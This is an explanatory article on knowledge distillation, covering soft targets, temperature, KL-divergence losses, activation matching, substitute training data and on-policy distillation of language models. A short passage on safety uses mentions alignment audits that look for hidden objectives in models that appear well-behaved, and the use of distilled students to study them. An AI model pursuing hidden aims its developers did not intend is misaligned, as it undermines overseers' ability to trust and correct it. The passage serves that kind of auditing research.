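# Distilling a neural network into a simpler one that behaves the same on chosen inputs

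## What does it mean to distil one neural network into another?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model to copy the behaviour of another. A developer runs a trained model, the teacher, on a collection of inputs and records its outputs, then trains a second model, the student, to give the same outputs on the same inputs. Developers usually do this to reduce running costs. Training can take months on a large cluster, but a model that serves millions of people has to answer each of them quickly and cheaply. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) describes the method as compressing a larger network into smaller, faster ones. AI safety researchers have since used the same procedure to build models that lack some dangerous ability, or to study models whose workings nobody can interpret.

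### What a network computes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to a target.

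In a classifier, the last layer produces one raw score for each possible answer. These scores are the logits. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for answer $i$ and $q_i$ is its probability. Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes gives the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are roughly 67%, 24% and 9%. A language model computes probabilities in the same way, but its possible answers are the many thousands of word fragments that could come next in a text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and running again.

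Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Ba and Caruana point out in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014) that logits of 10, 20 and 30 yield the same probabilities as logits of −10, 0 and 10. Two networks can therefore have the same probabilities but different logits, so "the same output" is ambiguous unless we specify which output to compare and how to measure a mismatch.

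### The task, stated formally

Write $T(x)$ for the teacher's output on an input $x$, and $S(x)$ for the student's. The developer picks a class $\mathcal{G}$ of simpler models from which the student must come, a distance $d$ between outputs, and a distribution $D$ over inputs, the distillation distribution. The task is then to find

$$S^* = \arg\min_{S \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\, d(S(x), T(x)) \,\big]$$

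The developer wants the model in the class whose outputs are closest, on average, to the teacher's on inputs drawn from $D$. In practice, the developer has only a finite sample from $D$, so they minimise the average distance over that sample.

This formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a student that matches the teacher exactly, including its mistakes, gets a perfect score. We therefore distinguish fidelity, which is how closely the student matches the teacher, from accuracy, which is how often a model is right.

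*Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) gives a precise version for classifiers. The distance is 0 when the student $S$ and the teacher $T$ choose the same label and 1 when they differ, so the average distance is the probability that they disagree, $\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}[S(x) \neq T(x)]$. A distillation algorithm succeeds if, for any distribution $D$ and any teacher from a given source class, this probability is at most $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the random draw of samples.

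The simpler class may not contain a good copy of the teacher, so Boix-Adserà adds an "agnostic" variant, in which the student's error only has to come within $\epsilon$ of that of the best model in its class. For example, if the best small decision tree disagrees with the teacher on 12% of inputs, an algorithm that finds a tree with 13% disagreement has done nearly as well as possible, even though the tree is still a poor copy. A bad copy can come from a bad search or from a class that is too simple, and the error rate alone is not enough to tell which.

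The definition also concerns only outputs. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) defend this choice in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argue that people tend to identify a network's knowledge with its particular weights, which makes it hard to see how a network with a different form could have the same knowledge. They propose treating knowledge as a learned mapping from inputs to outputs. Under this definition, a student can match its teacher perfectly on $D$ but compute its outputs quite differently. According to Haskins and Adams, what happens to the internal computation during distillation remains poorly understood.

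### What the choice of inputs fixes

Suppose a furniture shop wants its own chatbot. It takes a general chatbot as the teacher, collects fifty thousand customer messages about late deliveries, refunds and missing screws, and trains a student to answer them as the teacher does. The messages are a sample from $D$, and training on them determines how the student behaves on similar messages. A student that imitates the teacher accurately will also copy behaviour the shop doesn't want, such as promising refunds too freely.

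The teacher can also write sonnets and explain organic chemistry, but the average doesn't include those tasks. Two students with identical errors on customer messages would therefore score the same on the training objective, even if they differed completely on chemistry. A student that began with random weights has had little chance to learn any chemistry, but one that began as a ready-made language model may retain what it had already learned. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, a research agenda on the Alignment Forum, cites several studies in which large language models resisted forgetting what they had learned before.

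High average agreement can also hide failures on rare inputs within $D$. If one message in a thousand reports that a wardrobe has fallen on someone, the student can mishandle every such message and still agree with the teacher on 99.9% of inputs.

In a small experiment, Hinton and colleagues tested a student on inputs outside $D$. Their teacher recognised handwritten digits, and they removed every 3 from the images on which the student trained. On the test set the student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, so it recognised about 87% of the examples of a digit it had never seen. Most of the errors came from a single parameter, a constant added to the logit for "3", which training had left much too low. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the threes right. (They chose 3.5 because it gave the best test result, so the 98.6% is somewhat optimistic.) The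 student probably learned about threes from the teacher's probabilities on other digits, since the teacher gives a 2 that looks a little like a 3 a slightly higher probability of being one.

The effect was weaker when the training images included only 7s and 8s. The student then misclassified 47.3% of the test set, or 13.2% after a similar correction. So a student may either lose or keep an ability when the topic is left out of $D$.

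### Four senses of "simpler"

*Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis that applies distillation in three fields, describes moving knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one, and defines both words separately for each field. "Simpler" also needs defining, because it has at least four meanings in work on distillation, and a student can be simpler in one sense but not in another.

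"Simpler" most often means having fewer parameters, which saves memory and computation. It can also mean having fewer layers, as it did for Ba and Caruana, and a network with fewer layers can have more parameters. In one of their image-recognition experiments, the shallow student had about 70 million parameters, while its teacher, a group of four deeper networks, had about 140,000. Deep convolutional networks reuse the same small set of weights across an image, which the shallow student mostly could not do.

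A model can also be simpler because people can read it. Boix-Adserà gives linear functions and decision trees as examples of such transparent models. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about the input that ends in an answer. A small model is not necessarily readable. A network with ten thousand weights is tiny by today's standards, but nobody can tell what it does by looking at the weights.

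A student can also be simpler than its teacher in the sense that it contains less knowledge. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly assumes a student with about as many parameters as the teacher. By choosing the inputs and filtering the outputs, a developer might produce a capable model with very little explicit knowledge of, for instance, AI itself. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) also aim for a student with less knowledge. They train a student with random initial weights on the outputs of a model that has already gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove a particular capability or body of knowledge. In Boix-Adserà's formalism, distilling into the teacher's own class is trivial, since the algorithm can return the teacher unchanged. That would not help Redwood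 or Lee, Foote and colleagues, who want a student that matches the teacher on $D$ and differs from it elsewhere.

Finally, a model may be simpler because its complete description takes fewer bits. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) uses "distillation" to mean compressing an AI system so that it keeps its ability to learn but loses most of its factual knowledge. A system could be simple in this sense and still be extremely capable.

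### Pruning, quantization and training on labels

*An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (O'Neill, 2020) lists distillation as one of several ways to shrink a network, along with pruning and quantization. Pruning removes weights from a trained network, typically by setting them to zero. Quantization stores each weight less precisely; going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the storage to a quarter. Both methods alter the teacher itself, whereas distillation trains a separate network, which may have a different architecture, and needs only outputs from the teacher. The methods combine easily. For example, a developer can distil a model and then quantize the student.

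Which methods count as distillation is partly a matter of convention. Boix-Adserà requires only that the simpler model approximate the original, so he counts pruning and quantization as distillation too.

Ordinary training takes its targets from the data. Someone has labelled each photograph "cat" or "dog", and the network learns to reproduce the labels. In distillation the targets come from the teacher, which can supply one for any input, so the data need not be labelled. The teacher can also supply its full set of probabilities, called a soft target, rather than a single answer. Developers often use both the teacher's outputs and the labels. Hinton and colleagues found that giving the correct labels a small weight in training helped, since a small student usually cannot match the teacher exactly and does better when its errors lean towards the correct answer.

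Access to the teacher can make a function far easier to learn. Boix-Adserà considers functions of $d$ yes-or-no inputs that depend on only $k$ of them. Computer scientists conjecture that learning such a function from noisy examples takes at least on the order of $d^k$ steps, which is $10^{15}$ for $d = 1000$ and $k = 5$. Someone with a teacher network that already computes the function can query it on inputs of their choosing. The number of steps then grows with $2^k$, which is 32 here, and with a power of $d$ whose exponent does not rise with $k$.

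He also proves a more general result for countable classes of models. If every teacher in the source class has arbitrarily close copies in the simpler class, then on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\epsilon$ samples are enough, however large the two classes are. But the theorem does not give a fast algorithm for finding the copy, and someone still has to train the teacher.

### Origins, 2000 to 2015

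Researchers were distilling models before the practice had that name. In *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers*, Zeng and Martinez (2000) trained one network to imitate an ensemble, a group of models that pool their answers. Ensembles tend to be more accurate than their members but take a lot of memory and computation. Zeng and Martinez cited earlier work by Craven and Shavlik, who had extracted rules and decision trees from trained networks.

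In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil passed unlabelled data through a large ensemble, collected the scores, and trained a small network on them, according to Ba and Caruana. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

Ba and Caruana then used the method to test whether deep networks need to be deep. On a standard speech-recognition test, a network with a single non-linear hidden layer and about 12 million parameters got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong after training on labels. A student of similar size and depth, which copied an ensemble of nine deeper networks, got 21.6% wrong. The student did slightly better than a network with three hidden layers and about as many parameters (21.9%), but much worse than the ensemble (18.5%). The shallow network could therefore represent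 a better function than training on labels had found. Ba and Caruana suggested that depth may make learning easier without always being essential. However, *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (2016) found that image networks do need to be deep and convolutional, even when they are students copying very accurate teachers.

Hinton and colleagues named the strategy "distillation" and credited Caruana's group with pioneering it. They added an adjustable setting, the temperature, that softens the teacher's probabilities, and showed that the earlier practice of matching logits is a special case. They also tested distillation on a speech model close to the one Android voice search then used. A single network classified 58.9% of short stretches of sound correctly, and an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%. One distilled network reached 60.8%, keeping most of the ensemble's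 gain while taking a tenth of the computation to run.

### Downgrading and auditing

All of this work aimed at cheaper or more accurate models. Describing the safety uses of distillation requires two more terms. Downgrading means deliberately replacing a model with a less capable or less knowledgeable one for safety. The word has no fixed technical meaning, and other writers use terms that only partly overlap with it. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* uses "scoping" to mean giving a model only the abilities its application requires. Making a model somewhat worse at everything would downgrade it without scoping it. According to the post, distillation on a few target tasks is likely to remove other abilities, but nobody had yet systematically studied compression as a way to do this on purpose. Redwood Research uses the term "capability and knowledge control".

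An audit is a systematic investigation of how a model behaves and why. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a post by the AI developer Anthropic, describes one kind, the alignment audit, which checks whether a model that appears to behave well has aims its developers did not intend. In an audit, investigators examine the student because the teacher is too large or too opaque to examine directly. Their findings apply to the teacher only as far as the student matches it, on the kinds of input where someone has checked.

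## How is a student trained to match a teacher's outputs?

To distil a classifier, a developer gathers inputs, such as photographs. They run each one through the trained teacher, whose weights stay fixed, and record its logits or probabilities. They then run a batch of the same photographs through the student and use a formula called the loss to measure the mismatch between the two models' outputs. They use calculus to find the gradient of the loss, which is how a small change in each of the student's weights would affect it. They move every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeat with the next batch. Training usually takes many passes over the whole collection, called epochs.

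### Soft targets and temperature

Suppose the teacher gives a photograph of a cat the logits 5, 3 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox". The softmax function turns these into probabilities of about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. These probabilities, used as a soft target, give the student more information than the label "cat" would, because they also show that the teacher rates "dog" about twenty times as likely as "fox". Another cat, with a narrower face and redder fur, might get the opposite ranking. Over thousands of photographs, the student learns which features the teacher associates with dogs and which with foxes, even from pictures that contain neither.

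When a teacher is very accurate, much of this information is in tiny probabilities. In their slides *Dark knowledge*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean give the example of a dog picture with probabilities of 0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "cat", one in a million for "cow" and one in a billion for "car". The teacher rates "cow" a thousand times more likely than "car", but both probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect the loss.

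Temperature fixes this. The developer divides every logit by a number $\tau$ before applying softmax. If $v_i$ is the teacher's logit for answer $i$, its softened probability is

$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{v_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 4$, the logits 5, 3 and 0 become 1.25, 0.75 and 0. Their exponentials are about 3.49, 2.12 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.528, 0.320 and 0.151. The ranking is the same, but the fox's probability has risen from under 1% to 15%. Raising the temperature makes the less likely answers count for more in training, but it adds no information, since the logits haven't changed. The classical method divides the student's logits by the same $\tau$ during training, then runs the finished student at a temperature of 1.

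### The classical loss

When labels are available, the developer can train on both labels and soft targets. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, write the combined loss in a form equivalent to this one:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\Big[-\sum_i y_i \log q_i(1)\Big] + \alpha\,\tau^2 \sum_i p_i(\tau)\log\frac{p_i(\tau)}{q_i(\tau)}$$

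Here $q_i(\tau)$ is the student's probability for answer $i$ at temperature $\tau$, computed from its own logits $z_i$. The label $y_i$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

The first term is the ordinary loss for training on labels. It is large when the student gives the correct answer a low probability. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from the teacher's softened probabilities to the student's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and it grows fastest when the student gives a very low probability to an answer to which the teacher gives a high probability.

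The factor $\tau^2$ keeps the two terms in balance. Without it, the gradient of the soft-target term with respect to the student's logit $z_i$ is

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\big(q_i(\tau) - p_i(\tau)\big)$$

The $1/\tau$ comes from dividing the logits by $\tau$. The difference in brackets also shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\tau$, because a high temperature pulls both sets of probabilities towards an even split. The gradient therefore falls roughly as $1/\tau^2$. Raising $\tau$ from 2 to 20 without correcting for this would shrink the gradient from the soft targets about a hundredfold, and the gradient from the labels would dominate training. Multiplying the soft-target loss by $\tau^2$ lets a developer try different temperatures without choosing a new $\alpha$ each time.

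Researchers disagree about whether the labels help. Hinton and colleagues gave them a small weight, but Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on new images kept rising as $\alpha$ approached 1, so they dropped the labels from their later experiments. Their teacher was well trained, and the labels would presumably help more with a worse one.

### Why a very high temperature amounts to matching logits

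For a small number $x$, $e^x$ is close to $1 + x$. When $\tau$ is much larger than the logits, every $v_i/\tau$ is small, so with $N$ possible answers

$$p_i(\tau) \approx \frac{1 + v_i/\tau}{N + \sum_j v_j/\tau}$$

Suppose that the teacher's logits add up to zero for each input, and so do the student's. The sum in the denominator then disappears, leaving $p_i(\tau) \approx 1/N + v_i/(N\tau)$ for the teacher and the same expression with $z_i$ for the student. Substituting both into the gradient and including the factor $\tau^2$ gives

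$$\tau\big(q_i(\tau) - p_i(\tau)\big) \approx \frac{1}{N}(z_i - v_i)$$

This is also the gradient of $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (z_i - v_i)^2$, the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits. So at a high enough temperature, training on soft targets is the same as training the student to reproduce the teacher's logits.

The cat photograph illustrates this change for a student whose three logits all start at 0, so that it gives each animal a probability of one third. The table lists the push on each logit, which is the negative of the gradient above.

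| Temperature | Teacher's probabilities | Push on "cat" | Push on "dog" | Push on "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876, 0.119, 0.006 | +0.54 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 0.528, 0.320, 0.151 | +0.78 | −0.05 | −0.73 |
| 20 | 0.373, 0.337, 0.290 | +0.79 | +0.08 | −0.86 |
| Infinite (limit) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | +0.78 | +0.11 | −0.89 |

At temperature 1, training lowers "dog" and "fox" similarly, because the student gives each 33%, which is too high. At high temperatures, it lowers "fox" a lot but raises "dog" slightly, because the teacher's logit for "dog" is 3, just above the average of about 2.67.

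The assumption that the logits add up to zero does not hold exactly. Kim and colleagues showed that, without it, the gradient in the high-temperature limit depends only on the differences between logits. The student can then match the teacher's probabilities perfectly even if all of its logits are too high or too low by the same amount. In their experiments, the student's average logit drifted away from zero as the temperature rose. Directly minimising the squared difference between the student's and teacher's logits removes the drift.

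They also compared the options on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. A 16-layer student copied a 28-layer teacher that was twice as wide. Trained on labels alone, the student classified 72.7% of test images correctly. With soft targets, it reached 72.9% at temperature $\tau = 1$, 74.9% at $\tau = 5$ and 75.5% as the temperature approached infinity, about the same as with direct logit matching. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the gradient depends only on whether the two models give the same top answer.

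Matching every logit isn't always best, however. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that the teacher's training hardly constrains its very negative logits, so those may be mostly noise. A small student may also lack the capacity to match every logit. Hinton and colleagues' digit-recognition student did about equally well at any temperature above 8 when each of its two hidden layers had 300 or more units, but with only 30 units per layer, it did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues explain in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that a moderate temperature lets a small student concentrate on the teacher's top few answers.

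### The 2015 experiments on digits and speech

Hinton and colleagues trained their digit teacher on 60,000 handwritten digits, shifting the images by up to two pixels so that it would cope with off-centre digits. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units and made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer, trained on labels without the shifted images, made 146 errors. Adding the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20 reduced this to 74. The small network had never trained on a shifted digit, so the soft targets must have carried over some of what the teacher had learned from them.

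The student that trained without any 3s, described earlier, made 109 errors in all once the researchers had corrected its constant for that digit.

The speech networks described earlier each had about 85 million parameters and trained on 2,000 hours of speech. The ensemble's advantage was smaller in the final transcripts. A single network trained on labels got 10.9% of words wrong, while the ensemble and its student each got 10.7% wrong.

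Soft targets helped in a second speech experiment because they passed on regularities that the teacher had found in data the student never saw. Hinton and colleagues trained the same 85-million-parameter network on only 3% of the data, about 20 million examples. With labels alone, its accuracy on test sounds peaked at 44.5% and then fell sharply as it began to memorise the training examples. With soft targets from a teacher trained on all the data, it settled at 57.0%, close to the teacher's 58.9%.

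### How much the small probabilities matter

Soft targets might also help simply because they stop the student from becoming too confident. A developer can get that effect without a teacher through label smoothing, which replaces each label with, say, 90% for the right answer and splits the remaining 10% evenly among the others. According to Kim and colleagues, one group improved its students even after shuffling the teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers, and another improved its students using poorly trained teachers. Neither result would make sense if the benefit came only from the teacher's knowledge of which classes look alike.

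More recent experiments suggest that this knowledge matters, though more for some tasks than others. In *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (2024), Frank and Davis distilled a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. A student trained on only the teacher's top answer for each image scored 96.1%, while one trained on the full soft targets scored 96.0%. When they replaced the photographs with abstract computer-generated patterns, the top answer alone gave 91.7% and soft targets gave 94.0%. The smaller probabilities seem to help most when the training inputs are unlike those the student will later be used on.

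The same two researchers returned to the question in *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2026). At a temperature of 10, their teachers' probabilities looked almost uniform, with the top answer less than 0.01 above the others. They replaced these targets with smoothed labels that were just as even on average but gave every wrong answer the same probability. Students trained on the smoothed labels did worse than those trained on the teachers' probabilities, so differences of around 0.0001 between wrong answers still carried useful information.

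The 2026 study also tested nine temperatures from 1 to 40. Temperatures of 10 or more worked surprisingly well if training was long and the teacher had first learned from a large, general image collection. For teachers trained from scratch on the target task, a temperature of 1 was often best. These teachers gave wrong answers more nearly equal probabilities, so a high temperature had smaller differences to bring out. None of seven newer ways of comparing outputs consistently beat the 2015 recipe.

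Other studies recommend different temperatures. In *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), a temperature of 2 worked slightly better than the others, while *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that 1 was best for language models of every size tested. The choice can matter quite a bit. For one pair of image networks in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), student accuracy differed by 3.3 percentage points between the best and worst combinations of teacher and student temperature. Developers still mostly find a good value by trying several.

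### Matching internal activations

The developer can also train the student to reproduce some of the teacher's activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers produce for each input. *FitNets* (Romero, Ballas and colleagues, 2014) introduced this method to help train students that were thinner than their teachers but had more layers, because such networks were hard to train.

They chose one layer in the middle of the teacher and one in the middle of the student. The student's layer was narrower, so its list of activations was shorter than the teacher's. They therefore added a small extra layer, the regressor, to convert the student's list to the right length. The first stage of training minimises

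$$\frac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert h_T(x) - r(h_S(x)) \big\rVert^2$$

where $h_T(x)$ and $h_S(x)$ are the two lists of activations for input $x$, and $r$ is the regressor. This stage trains only the regressor and the student's layers up to the chosen one. The second stage drops the regressor and trains the whole student on labels and soft targets as usual, so activation matching only provides a better starting point.

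Romero and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a student that had about 30,000 parameters, compared with the teacher's 361,000. When trained on labels, the student had an error rate of 1.9%. Output matching cut this to 0.65%, and adding the first stage, activation matching, cut it to 0.51%, slightly below the teacher's 0.55%. On CIFAR-10, a student with 36 times fewer parameters than its teacher ran 13 times faster and reached 89.0% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 90.2%. Under the study's tightest limit on computation, the researchers could train students of at most five layers on labels and seven by output matching, but with activation matching they trained students of 13 layers.

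Later methods changed what the student has to match. Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, describe several. One copies the boundaries at which hidden units switch on. Another, Knowledge Review, compares layers at different depths as well as corresponding ones. Others match the similarities between pairs of inputs, so that two photographs the teacher represents alike are also alike for the student. (A further variant matches how the teacher's outputs respond to small changes in the input, and a later section covers it.)

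The benefit of also matching activations depends on how good the output matching is. Kim and colleagues compared both approaches on CIFAR-100 with the 16-layer student described above. FitNets reached 73.7% accuracy, against 73.5% for a standard soft-target recipe. The best of the later activation methods reached 75.6%, but direct logit matching reached 75.5% using outputs alone and was the most accurate method with two larger students.

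Activation matching has drawbacks too. The developer needs to read the teacher's intermediate layers, which usually requires having its weights, so the method is unavailable to someone who can only send queries to another company's model. The developer must also decide which layers to pair, which *Optimizing LLMs for Resource-Constrained Environments* (2025) lists as an open problem, and a poor choice can limit the student's performance. Romero and colleagues warned that matching a layer too near the student's output leaves the student too little freedom. Comparing activations also takes extra computation and becomes awkward when the two architectures differ a lot.

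### Where the inputs come from

The simplest option is to train the student on the teacher's training data, as Hinton and colleagues did for handwritten digits. The developer can also add unlabelled data, which is often far cheaper to collect than labelled data.

Developers can get more training examples from a small set of images by cropping, flipping or distorting them. In ordinary training, a tight crop of a cat photograph may show only the sofa but still be labelled "cat". In distillation, the teacher can process the crop and produce a target that fits what it shows. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, found that this works only if the teacher and student receive exactly the same crop. Many developers save computation by running the teacher once on each original image and reusing the recorded output. Students trained this way matched the recorded outputs very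 closely but did worse on new images.

Beyer and colleagues also blended pairs of photographs in random proportions. The blends don't look like anything real, but the teacher still gives an output for them, and the student can learn to match it. On four small and medium-sized collections, the student eventually matched a teacher that needed about ten times as much computation to run, but only after far more epochs than developers normally use. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained a standard 50-layer network for 9,600 epochs, and it reached 82.8% accuracy, 4.4 points above an earlier version of the same network.

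Sometimes the original data is missing, for example because a company has released a model but kept its training images private. Frank and Davis's 2024 experiments show how far substitutes can go. Their CIFAR-10 teacher scored 95.5%. Students trained on different inputs scored as follows on the CIFAR-10 test set:

| Inputs used for distillation | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 images | 96.0% |
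| Photographs of other kinds of object | 94.7% |
| Computer-generated patterns | 94.0% |
| Random coloured shapes | 92.1% |
| Random noise | 69.2% |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.4% |

The aircraft photographs did far worse than noise because the teacher sorted nearly all of them into very few of its ten classes, presumably mostly "aeroplane", so the student learned almost nothing about the other classes. When Frank and Davis altered the photographs slightly to push the teacher towards other answers, the student's accuracy rose to 88.1%. Substitutes did less well on finer distinctions. With a teacher that recognised 37 breeds of cat and dog, the student reached 72.6% accuracy using the computer-generated patterns, against 86.8% using the original photographs.

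A developer with no suitable images can also train a second network to generate them, usually by rewarding it when the teacher sorts the images evenly into its classes. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, a student trained with the best such generator reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 95.5% using the original images, but the process took about 48 hours instead of two. The ready-made patterns, which need no generator, gave 93.8%.

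## How are large language models distilled?

A language model builds text from word fragments called tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a recent family of Chinese models, describes a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. At any single point in a text, a developer can compare the teacher's probabilities with the student's as they would for a photograph. But a reply may run to thousands of tokens, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one.

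Write $T(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$ for the probability that the teacher gives to the $n$-th token of a reply, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. The probability of a whole reply $y$ of $L$ tokens is then the product

$$T(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{L} T(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$$

Nobody can record this number for every possible reply, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{510}$ replies of 100 tokens. The student must also match the teacher on a new kind of input, a prompt followed by an unfinished reply, so the distillation distribution depends on who wrote the unfinished reply. It could be a person, the teacher or the student itself, and the main methods differ mostly in this choice.

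### Matching probabilities on fixed text

The most direct method uses existing texts, such as customers' questions with replies from human staff, and treats each position in them as a separate classification problem. The developer trains the student to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's next-token probabilities to the student's, averaged over all positions.

Kim and Rush (2016) called this word-level distillation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. The developer needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or at least for the most likely tokens. The two models must also split text into the same tokens so that their probabilities can be compared.

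### Fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote

Kim and Rush worked on machine translation, and they wanted the student to match the teacher's distribution over whole translations. The corresponding loss is

$$-\sum_{y} T(y \mid x)\,\log S(y \mid x)$$

where $S$ is the student's probability and the sum runs over every possible translation. Since nobody can compute that sum, they kept only one term, the teacher's most probable translation. Even that is hard to find exactly, so they approximated it with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step. This leaves a very simple procedure:

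1. Give the teacher a collection of prompts.
2. Save the reply it writes to each one.
3. Train the student to predict every token of those replies, exactly as if people had written them.

Kim and Rush's teacher model had 221 million parameters, and their main student had 84 million. They scored English-to-German translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. "Greedy" means the model picks the most likely word at each step.

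| Model | BLEU, greedy | BLEU, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Student trained on human translations | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| The same, plus the teacher's word probabilities | 15.4 | 17.7 |
| Student trained on the teacher's translations | 18.9 | 19.0 |

The student trained on the teacher's translations did nearly as well without beam search as the teacher did with it, and ran about ten times faster. It had not learned the teacher's full distribution. The teacher's greedy translation accounted for 1.3% of its total probability on average, and the student's for 16.9%. Training on the teacher's translations also lowered the probabilities the student gave to human translations, even though it improved the student's own. Kim and Rush suggested that a small model does better when it uses its parameters to model the teacher's typical output rather than the full distribution.

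Developers can also sample replies at random from the teacher's distribution. The average loss on sampled replies is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\big[-\log S(y \mid x)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(T \,\|\, S) + H(T)$$

The term $H(T)$ measures how varied the teacher's replies are and does not depend on the student. Training on enough sampled text therefore minimises the KL divergence from teacher to student, even though the developer never sees the teacher's probabilities. The signal is noisier because each position gives one token instead of the full list of probabilities. But this is the only one of the three methods that works when the developer can reach the teacher only through a service that returns just text.

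### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and the order has visible effects when the outputs are text. Suppose a customer asks the furniture shop's chatbot how to stop a table wobbling. The teacher is equally likely to recommend tightening the bolts or putting a pad under the short leg, and very occasionally recommends sawing a piece off the longest leg. Two students are too small to reproduce these probabilities.

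| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the bolts | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Saw a piece off a leg | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Put a pad under a leg | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| KL from teacher to student | | **0.32** | 1.24 |
| KL from student to teacher | | 0.68 | **0.58** |

KL from teacher to student, often called forward KL, weights each answer by how often the teacher gives it. Student B does badly because it gives the pad a probability of only 0.02, while the teacher gives it 0.49. This adds $0.49 \ln(0.49/0.02) \approx 1.57$ to student B's total. Student A's high probability for the saw adds almost nothing to its total because the teacher rarely gives that answer.

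Reverse KL, the KL from student to teacher, weights each answer by how often the student gives it. Student A's saw recommendations now add $0.33 \ln(0.33/0.02) \approx 0.94$ to the total, while student B's omission of the pad adds nothing.

Forward KL therefore favours a student that covers everything the teacher might write, even if it also writes things the teacher hardly ever would. A, for example, tells a third of its customers to saw a leg off their table. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) warns that this can lead to hallucination and low-quality text. Reverse KL favours a student that keeps to part of what the teacher writes, which researchers call mode-seeking behaviour. B gives nearly all its customers the same sensible advice.

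The direction of the divergence matters most when the student is much smaller than its teacher, because a student that could match the teacher exactly would bring the divergence to zero in both directions.

### How errors compound

A student trained only on the teacher's text learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would not, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tokens without a slip and less than a 1% chance of getting through 500. After a slip, it is continuing text unlike its training data, so it is more likely to slip again. For example, if the teacher never writes that 7 × 8 = 54, the training data contains no example of how to recover from that mistake.

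This mismatch between training and use is usually called exposure bias. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. Agarwal and colleagues cite one study that argued it may not be critical and several that linked it to poor text. Exposure bias should matter most for long replies.

### On-policy distillation

The remedy is to train the student on its own text. The approach comes from robotics and other work on imitation, where a learner acts, an expert labels what it should have done in each situation it got into, and the learner trains on those labels. For language models the steps are:

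1. Give the student a batch of prompts and let it write a reply to each.
2. Run the teacher over each reply and record the probability it gives to every token that the student chose.
3. Score each token by $\log T(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) - \log S(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})$.
4. Adjust the student's weights to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated student, whose replies will now be different.

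This example treats each piece of advice about the table as a single token. When student A recommends the saw, its score is $\ln(0.02/0.33) \approx -2.8$. When it recommends either of the other remedies, its score is about +0.4, so training moves A away from the saw. Student B gets −0.7 for the bolts and +3.2 for the pad, but it rarely receives the higher score because it suggests the pad only once in fifty replies, and a student that never suggested the pad would never receive that score.

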